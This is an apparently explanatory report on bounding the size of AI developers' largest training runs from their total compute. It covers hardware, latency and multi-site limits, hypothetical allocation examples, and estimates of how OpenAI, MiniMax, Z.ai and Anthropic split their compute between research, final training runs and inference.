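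For example, suppose a developer planned a 12-month run and then delayed the start by three months. It would lose a quarter of its training time, but each remaining month would achieve about 42% more, so the run would achieve about 6% more overall. With a six-month run, the same delay would take away half the training time, and the run would achieve almost 30% less.

A company or government that cared only about the size of its model, and not about getting the best result for its money, could train for longer than this limit. Sevilla and colleagues got limits from 6.5 months to 3.6 years, depending on which kinds of progress they included. They assumed that developers buy their chips. A developer that rents has a reason to wait and then train briefly on many more chips, as long as its run needs only a small part of the capacity on the market.

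Leading developers have been lengthening their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. The limit lowers the bound only slightly when a fleet is growing fast. A run on all of OpenAI's chips for the last nine months of 2025 would have used about 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 87% of the year's total, because the company had relatively few chips in the first three months.

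### Chips on a single campus

Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. OpenAI's fleet was spread over many sites. If a training run had to fit on one campus, the size of the largest campus, rather than the whole fleet, would limit it.

The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 90 days, a campus of that size could perform about 1.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) similarly estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the largest data centre at the time, could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, those runs total 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

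The next table shows how far each assumption lowers the bound for a fleet like OpenAI's. The central estimates use median chip counts, 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation. The high estimates use chip counts from the top of the interval, 8-bit arithmetic and full utilisation. The campus is an exception, with 500,000 H100-equivalents in both columns.

| Largest possible run | Central estimate (FLOP) | High estimate (FLOP) |
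|---|---|---|
| All of 2025, whole fleet | 9.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Last nine months of 2025, whole fleet | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 6.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 90 days, whole end-2025 fleet | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 90 days, one campus | 1.35 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 × 10²⁷ |

Even the lowest figure is more than twice the training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. The high estimate for a single campus is close to the central estimate for the whole fleet over the year, so the assumptions about arithmetic and utilisation matter about as much as whether a run must fit on one site.

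The campus limit also goes out of date quickly. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Under the central assumptions, it could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice as much as the Indiana campus a year earlier.

### Delays between chips

Adding chips doesn't speed up a run indefinitely, even on one campus. Training software processes text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then combine their proposed adjustments so the copies stay identical.

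Doubling the number of groups halves the calculation each must do per batch. But each group still has to receive about two numbers for every parameter in the model, so communication does not fall in the same way. Eventually the chips spend so long exchanging numbers that utilisation falls. Larger batches would give each group more to do between exchanges, but beyond the critical batch size, extra text in a batch improves the model very little.

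*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that data movement starts to reduce utilisation at about 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run on H100-era hardware. The fastest connections available at the time would raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, latency (the minimum time each operation takes, however many chips share it) makes the run impossible even at low utilisation.

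Latency matters because much of training has to happen in order. The chips must finish one layer of the network before they start the next, and finish one batch before they start the next. The shortest possible run is therefore

number of batches × number of layers × minimum time per layer

In a 2024 example from Epoch AI, each batch requires eight successive matrix multiplications per layer, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Within a single server, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including communication, so each layer takes at least about 110 microseconds.

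Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 microseconds and assumed batches of 60 million tokens and a run of nine months. The largest model that could finish in time would have 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 14 quadrillion tokens in about 230 million batches, which leaves a tenth of a second for each batch. The run would take about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Including the slower communication between servers reduces the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Allowing for uncertainty about batch size and hardware, Epoch AI put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

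These limits are theoretical, since nobody has built a cluster large enough to test them. Better connections and models with fewer, wider layers would raise them. Both limits are also above what a single developer could do in 2025. The central estimate for 90 days on OpenAI's whole fleet, 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about half the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to start falling, and about one two-thousandth of the level at which they expect training to become impossible. But OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and one more year of such growth would take a 90-day run past the lower limit.

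### Training across several sites

Developers have trained models on chips in more than one building. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. According to *Multicluster training*, a technical reference page, OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5. A limit based on the largest campus can therefore be too low.

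Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable would connect them. Each site would process part of every batch and then exchange adjustments to the model with the others.

The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, that makes about 1.8 million batches, and the sites must process one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allows about a twentieth of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange between sites. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres through the cable. Including the time to send the adjustments for every parameter, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.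 Even if the chips did no calculation during these exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus.

This result depends on links that can carry 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would still add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Ordinary internet connections would be far too slow, so an analyst who knows that a developer's sites have nothing faster can use the largest campus as the limit for this kind of training. Without such evidence, a true upper bound has to include the whole fleet.

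The one-campus figure is more useful as a guide to what developers are likely to do. Epoch AI expects them to choose a single campus when they can get enough power there, because long-distance links add points of failure and complicate the engineering. However, some newer training methods depend less on fast links. They use much of their compute to have a model generate text or attempt tasks, which chips at different sites can do with much less communication than the example requires.

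## What splitting compute across many runs does to the inference

OpenAI performed roughly 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, based on the central estimate of its chips, and could in principle have put most of that into one model. But developers divide their compute among experiments, several models and users' requests. The upper bound holds however they divide it, though the largest run can be so far below the bound that the bound is of little use for estimating the run's size.

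Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Alder uses half of its compute to serve users and four-fifths of the rest for experiments. It divides the remainder equally among four final training runs.

| Alder's use of compute | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 5 × 10²⁷ | 50% |
| Experiments | 4 × 10²⁷ | 40% |
| Four final training runs together | 10²⁷ | 10% |
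| Each final training run | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5% |

Alder's largest run is one-fortieth of the bound. Birch puts 80% of its compute into a single run of 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 20% below the bound and 32 times the size of Alder's largest run, although both have the same total compute.

A more accurate count of chips would not distinguish Alder from Birch, because even a perfect measurement of total compute is compatible with both. This is an identification problem, which Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes from statistical imprecision. Identification problems remain however large the sample grows.

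### Smaller totals and larger models

A developer with less total compute can have the larger model. If a third developer performed 10²⁷ FLOP but put 80% of it into one run, that run would use 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times as much as Alder's largest run.

This possibility matters in the debate over US restrictions on selling AI chips to China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's national total matters less than whether it can concentrate enough compute in at least one lab. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment, since a company with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product but less of everything else. But a small enough total would rule out training even one leading model, which CSIS expects to take millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

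A developer's total compute can also grow while its largest new training run gets smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5's final training run probably took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found less compute-intensive ways to improve a model after its initial training on text, and testing them required many experiments.

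A much larger run would also have left too few chips for other work. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that such a run would probably have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them for users and experiments. OpenAI came close to that size only in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, for which Our World in Data lists an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest for any model so far.

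### When the number of runs sets a minimum

If all of a total T went to n training runs, the largest run took at least T/n, because the largest of a set of numbers is never below their average. Dijkstra (1986), in *The strange case of The Pigeon-hole Principle*, considered this the clearest form of the pigeonhole principle, which more often appears as a rule that if there are more objects than compartments, some compartment holds more than one. For training runs, it gives

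T/n ≤ largest run ≤ T

The minimum fails as soon as some of the compute goes to anything else. Suppose an outsider sees that Alder released four models and divides 10²⁸ by four. The result, 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is ten times the size of Alder's largest run, because only a tenth of the compute went to those four models. If other uses took U, the correct minimum is

(T − U) / n

For Alder, U is 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the formula gives a minimum of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is exactly the size of each run, because the four runs are equal in size. An outsider who knows nothing about U can't rule out that it equals T, in which case the developer trained nothing and the minimum is zero.

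Counting each experiment as a run would save the outsider from estimating the compute for experiments, but it would make n very large. If Alder's research compute of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP went to 10,000 experimental runs and the four final ones, the average would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 500 times below the true maximum. Outsiders also rarely know how many experiments a developer ran.

Overestimating total compute leaves the upper bound valid but can make the minimum for the largest run too high. A safe minimum therefore requires a low estimate of the total and high estimates of the other uses and the number of runs.

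### What the largest-run share is a share of

Writers who give a largest-run share divide the largest run by different totals. Alder's share could be any of three figures:

| Total used as the denominator | FLOP | Alder's largest-run share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 10²⁸ | 2.5% |
| Research compute | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Compute for released models | 10²⁷ | 25% |

All three are correct, but an analyst who applied Alder's 25% share to all of its compute would overestimate its largest run by a factor of ten.

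Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, define "largest model share" as the compute of the year's largest training run divided by the training compute of all models released that year, by every developer. They consider values from 5% to 50% plausible. Multiplying one company's total compute by these percentages would be a mistake, because the denominator covers the whole field and leaves out compute used for inference and experiments.

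Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending at three companies. Each figure combines all of a company's final runs, so the share of its largest run is the same or lower. Alder's final runs together account for 20% of its research compute, four times the share of its largest run.

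Denain and Wu also warn that final runs' share of spending can differ from their share of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose a developer spends 10% of its research budget on final runs, and each dollar spent on experiments yields half as many FLOP as a dollar spent on final runs. The final runs then account for 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, of the FLOP.

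An analyst who starts from a world total needs one more share, for the developer's part of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. These shares multiply. If Alder had an eighth of the world's compute, its largest run would take

1/8 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/320

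of the world total. The world total would still be a true upper bound on Alder's largest run, but it would be 320 times too high.

### Expressing the gap in years

Training compute has grown so fast that a large gap between the bound and the largest run can correspond to a fairly short time. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

gap in years = ln(bound / largest run) / ln g

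Our World in Data reports that the training compute of notable models, such as those that set a new state of the art or were widely used, has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 1.6 years and 40-fold in about 2.5 years. An analyst who mistook the bound for Alder's actual largest run would therefore overestimate that run by about two and a half years of typical growth. For Birch, the same mistake would amount to less than two months.

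The result depends on which models the growth rate describes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives fivefold yearly growth for leading language models, which shortens the gap for a factor of 40 to 2.3 years. But the record for the largest known run has risen more slowly recently. GPT-6 Astra took 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4, which came out about 14 months earlier, so the record grew only about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 40 would take almost seven years.

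Two data points are weak evidence of a slowdown, especially as both are estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that even Epoch AI's most confident figures have a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, and the figures Epoch calls speculative have a factor of 31. About half of notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run than GPT-6 Astra's may already have happened.

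The conversion also equates a year of growth in compute with a year of progress. Training methods improve over the same period, so a model trained two and a half years from now will probably be better than one trained with the same compute today.

### How many large runs a total allows

A total also limits how many runs can have reached a given size. If each of several runs took at least x FLOP, together they took at least x times their number, so

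number of runs of size x or more ≤ T / x

A developer with 10²⁸ FLOP could have done at most 1,000 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, 100 runs of 10²⁶, or 10 runs of 10²⁷. These limits are alternatives, since the developer can use the compute only once. At most one run could have used more than half of the total.

The limit becomes tighter if the analyst knows how much compute was available for training. Only 10²⁷ FLOP of Alder's compute went to final runs, so at most ten final runs could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Alder did four, each well above that size.

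Kumar and Manning use this reasoning to relate the largest run's share of compute to the number of competitors. If the largest run takes 50% of the compute for released models, at most two developers can have trained models of that size. If it takes 5%, as many as 20 can. The share also affects the number of slightly smaller models. In one of their examples, developers spend 10³⁰ FLOP on training in a year, and 90% of it goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run's share is 50%, that group has room for about five models of typical size. If the share is 5%, the largest model is a tenth as big, and the group has room for about 56. A regulator who knew only the total could not tell whether to prepare for a few very large models or dozens of smaller ones.

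Forecasters can also use a total to reject a set of predicted runs that would together need too much compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the largest run in each future year, then added up the compute for all the notable models in its forecast, including the largest. In the median scenario, the sum was about five times the compute of the largest run. A preliminary version implied more power demand in 2030 than the researchers thought reasonable, so they cut their assumed investment in that year's largest run from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion.

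### Narrowing the range

Outsiders often know something about how a developer uses its compute, and each fact can raise the minimum or lower the maximum. The table shows what an outsider could conclude about Alder's largest final run after learning one fact at a time.

| Newly learned fact | Minimum (FLOP) | Maximum (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute was 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 10²⁸ |
| Half of it served users | 0 | 5 × 10²⁷ |
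| Experiments took 4 × 10²⁷, and final runs took the rest | Above 0 | 10²⁷ |
| There were four final runs | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| The second-largest took 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends this step-by-step presentation because it shows how much each assumption contributes to the conclusion. For Alder, the facts about inference and experiments lower the maximum by a factor of ten. The number of runs doesn't change the maximum, but it gives the first useful minimum.

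The size of the second-largest run can be surprisingly informative. Suppose that n final runs took R FLOP in total and the second-largest took s. None of the remaining runs can be larger than s, so the largest run must account for whatever they leave over:

R − (n − 1)s ≤ largest run ≤ R − s

The largest run must also be at least s. If the second-largest of Alder's four runs had used only 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest would have used between 7 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶. An outsider who knows R and n can therefore infer from a small second-largest run that the largest run was large.

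For real developers, the inference load is often the easiest of these facts to estimate. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Halving the central estimate of 9.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP leaves 4.9 × 10²⁷ for the largest run. Transformer cites an estimate of 44% for inference, which leaves about 5.5 × 10²⁷. The result remains a true upper bound if the analyst subtracts only the smallest plausible amount of inference.

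### From a bound to an estimate

If the facts still leave a wide range, an analyst can judge what share of the total compute went to the largest run and multiply the total by that share. The result is an estimate, and it can be wrong even if the total is exactly right.

Suppose an analyst has studied developers similar to Alder and is 90% confident that the largest run takes between 1% and 20% of all compute. For a total of 10²⁸ FLOP, that is between 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that vary by large factors, is about 4.5 × 10²⁶. This estimate is less than twice the true figure of 2.5 × 10²⁶, while the upper bound of 10²⁸ is 40 times the true figure.

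The analyst should also allow for error in the total. If the total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, again with 90% confidence, and the two errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

√((ln 2)² + (ln 4.5)²) ≈ 1.65

This corresponds to a factor of about 5.2 either way, so the 90% range becomes roughly 9 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A perfect count of chips would reduce the factor only to 4.5, so the analyst would gain far more by learning how the developer divides its compute.

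Kumar and Manning handle this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation that varies the largest run's share of compute, compute growth and other inputs. They advise readers to use the whole interval, not just the median.

Manski describes a general trade-off in which stronger assumptions give more precise findings but are easier to dispute. Weak assumptions usually give only a range, but people who disagree about much else can accept it. Here the estimated range depends on the disputable assumption that the developer resembles those the analyst has studied. Birch does not resemble them, and its run of 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP is more than three times the top of the estimated range, though still below the bound. An inspector checking for a prohibited training run needs the bound, because a developer trying to build the largest model it can may concentrate its compute as Birch does.

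## How AI developers divide their compute

Whether a real developer is more like Alder or Birch depends on how it divides its compute. Developers seldom publish this, but outsiders can estimate it for three companies. Journalists have reported OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

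### OpenAI in 2024

The OpenAI figures come from documents that reached investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They put the year's spending at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was an accounting charge that spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies OpenAI incurred $2 billion in research compute costs in 2024. Outsiders don't know how the company separates research from training, so Epoch AI added the two to get about $5 billion of research compute, including training.

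Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI spent on the final training runs of the models it released or announced between about March 2024 and March 2025. These included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, an early version of the reasoning model o3, and the video generator Sora Turbo. The window starts and ends later than the spending year because developers usually release a model some months after paying to train it.

Most of the money went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about that model's hardware than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost from three ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, the cost is

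63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted it to dollars. GPT-4o, for example, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All the final runs together cost about $480 million.

| OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research compute | $4.5 billion | 66% |
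| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Final runs therefore took nearly 10% of research compute and 7% of all compute. GPT-4.5 alone, at $390 million, took about 8% of research compute and 6% of all compute. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the largest run's share at a leading developer, but it is rough. The run cost $130 million, or 2% of all compute spending, if all three GPT-4.5 inputs were at the low end of their ranges, and $1.2 billion, or 17%, if all three were at the high end.

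The total is uncertain as well. If the $1 billion charge covered the whole cost of research in 2024, research compute was $4 billion and the final runs took 12% of it. The documents' figures for the last quarter of the year were also projections. Epoch AI considers the totals plausible because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue and was losing a lot of money. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

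### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu made the same comparison for the two Chinese companies in March 2026. They took spending on research compute from the stock-market filings for the latest twelve months available, which were October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai. They compared it with the models each company released in the twelve-month window that began one quarter later, which for MiniMax was calendar year 2025.

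The filings don't give the cost of final runs. But both companies have published most of their models, and Epoch AI's database has estimates of the FLOP each one took. Denain and Wu converted these into dollars:

cost = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The term in brackets is the FLOP that one chip performs in an hour. Their calculation uses the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% for the initial training on text and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then cost between $12 million and $56 million.

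They combined these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw used the same utilisation and price for every model, because the researchers think these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore don't cancel out when the costs of several models are added up, and the intervals are wider than they would be with separate draws for each model.

The chip time needed for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. In this stage the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses less of their capacity. The study's main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20%, while its appendix gives 1 to 10%. The geometric mean of the second range is about a third of that of the first, so reinforcement learning would take about three times as much chip time under the appendix's assumption.

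The results, with the earlier estimate for OpenAI, are as follows. The final-run costs are the percentages multiplied by research spending.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Final training runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

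MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. The company disclosed too little about it for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put its cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They think the median is reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and developers tend to spend more on training the models that earn the most.

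Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research compute that went to final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because it removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but leaves Hailuo's experiments in the denominator. The 12.2% corresponds to about $17 million. Adding $5 million for Hailuo 02 would raise MiniMax's share to 16%, and adding $51 million, at the high end, would raise it to 48%.

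The denominators have problems too. Another Epoch AI dataset gives MiniMax's research compute as $142 million for January to September 2025, almost the same amount that Denain and Wu attribute to twelve months. If the shorter period is right, the yearly total was higher and the final runs' share was lower. Z.ai's figure covers only the computing services it bought from other companies, not the hardware it owned or leased, so its true share is probably somewhat below 12.3%.

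### From spending to the largest run

All these percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The difference could be smaller or even reversed for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, since that part of a final run also uses chips inefficiently. Nobody has published enough about chip utilisation in experiments to determine the size of the difference.

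The largest single run used a smaller share of compute than these percentages, which combine all final runs. At OpenAI the difference was small, because GPT-4.5 cost about four times as much as all the other final runs combined. If Hailuo 02 was MiniMax's largest run, that run's share was about 13% of research compute, based on a median cost of $18 million, compared with 22.6% for all final runs.

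An analyst who starts from total compute must also subtract the compute used for inference. The next table shows how four companies split their compute between research and inference.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
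| Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI considers the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. They come from press reports of the company's projections in December 2025, and the inference figure is based on the assumption that the whole cost of serving customers was compute.

Z.ai had few users to serve, so final training runs took almost as large a share of its total compute, about 12%, as of its research compute. At MiniMax, final runs took 22.6% of research compute and roughly 18% of total compute. At OpenAI, they took 9.6% of research compute and 7% of total compute. OpenAI's share of total compute would be even lower for 2025, because inference grew to about half of its compute that year.

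### What the rest of the research compute buys

Before a developer commits hundreds of millions of dollars to a final training run, it tests its plans on smaller models. Researchers try a new training method on a very small model, then repeat the test at several larger sizes to check whether the benefit holds. If a developer runs 300 experiments that each use 1% of the final run's compute, the experiments together use three times as much compute as the final run.

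Developers also use research compute to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by existing models, and to train models that they never release. Some of these models are failures, but others may be intermediate versions or models for internal use, which could in principle be larger than anything the company has released. Denain and Wu count only publicly released models as final runs, so the compute for a larger unreleased model would fall within the other 80 or 90%. They think all three companies probably released their largest models, or at least other versions of them.

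Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason why experiments might take even more compute in future. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is of little use without ideas to test. In one simple model of this relationship, by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

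If AI tools double the work researchers get done and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the developer also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast. Faster researchers therefore give a developer a reason to buy more compute for experiments. Unless its final training runs grow at the same pace, their share of its compute will fall.

Anthropic has published a small part of its own compute breakdown. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed that developers regularly disclose how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6% of research compute, and research by AI systems used about 12%. Neither figure shows how much compute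 went to a final training run.

It is easy to confuse the cost of a final training run with the whole cost of developing a model. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's technical report said that this figure covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the price of creating the model. If the final run had taken between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, the lowest and highest shares that Denain and Wu found, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million.

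### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu considered whether companies trailing the leaders might put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. Leading developers must find out for themselves which ideas work at scale. Followers can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, study how their models behave, or train on text those models generate. Even knowing that something is possible saves a follower from testing some of the alternatives.

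MiniMax fits the hypothesis, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. There is also direct evidence that it learned from a leader, since Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to use in training. Z.ai fits less well, because its share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's even though it was also behind OpenAI and spent far less.

Three companies are too few to show whether leaders and followers devote different shares of their compute to research, especially as MiniMax's high share may be due to its video model, Hailuo. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share is about the same as Z.ai's, and the uncertainty interval for that figure includes the estimates for all three companies. OpenAI's spending figures also come from leaked projections, while the Chinese companies' come from published accounts. A better test would compare several leaders and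 several followers over the same period, using the same definition of research compute.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that copying helps followers much. It points out that both Chinese companies still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't removed the need to experiment. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly when followers publish their models, and researchers move between companies in both directions.

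If true, the hypothesis would raise an analyst's estimate of a follower's largest run. A company that spends $200 million on research compute would spend $20 million on final runs if their share is 10%, and $50 million if it is 25%. On the present evidence, an analyst should allow for both.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's total

GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run as of December 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 total of about 10²⁸. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's compute that went to its largest run. According to *GPT 6*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, OpenAI began training Astra in about January 2026 and finished the initial phase in about July.

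Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If each dollar buys as much compute as it did in 2025, OpenAI's 2026 total will be around 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and Astra's run will be about 3% of it.

The Astra figure comes from Epoch AI's database. Our World in Data republished it in December 2026 without the calculation behind it, but public information about the hardware allows a rough check. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips in Texas for what it called its largest training run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive described them as Grace Blackwell systems.

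If these were GB200 chips, 100,000 of them would be about as fast as 253,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, they would perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 124 days in 16-bit arithmetic, or 62 days in 8-bit. Either fits the reported dates. But the same chips could have performed about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months of 8-bit arithmetic, so the hardware is consistent with both the estimate and a run nearly three times as large.

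The 253,000 H100-equivalents used for OpenAI's largest training run to date are about 15% of the 1.74 million that the company was using at the end of 2025, so it probably had more than four-fifths of its capacity free for other work during that run.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so its final training run can be compared with OpenAI's total compute for that year. Epoch AI estimates that this run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. With the midpoint assumptions about chips and duration and 35% utilisation, GPT-4.5's run would have taken about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5's would then have taken at most about 2% of OpenAI's 2025 total. OpenAI may also have done a larger run that year for a model that outsiders don't know about.

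### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would bring better data. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic made its filing public in October. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to a filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, for a nine-month total of almost $19 billion.

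Turning this into FLOP is harder. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the filing omits how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity is in use. They also note that Anthropic spent $5 billion of the third-quarter total on short-term compute, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Anthropic's compute therefore grew more slowly that quarter than its spending.

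In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

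A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is very small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its end-2025 fleet of about 1.19 million H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in under three days at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilisation and price, the run would cost between $120 million and $560 million, or 0.6% to 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026.

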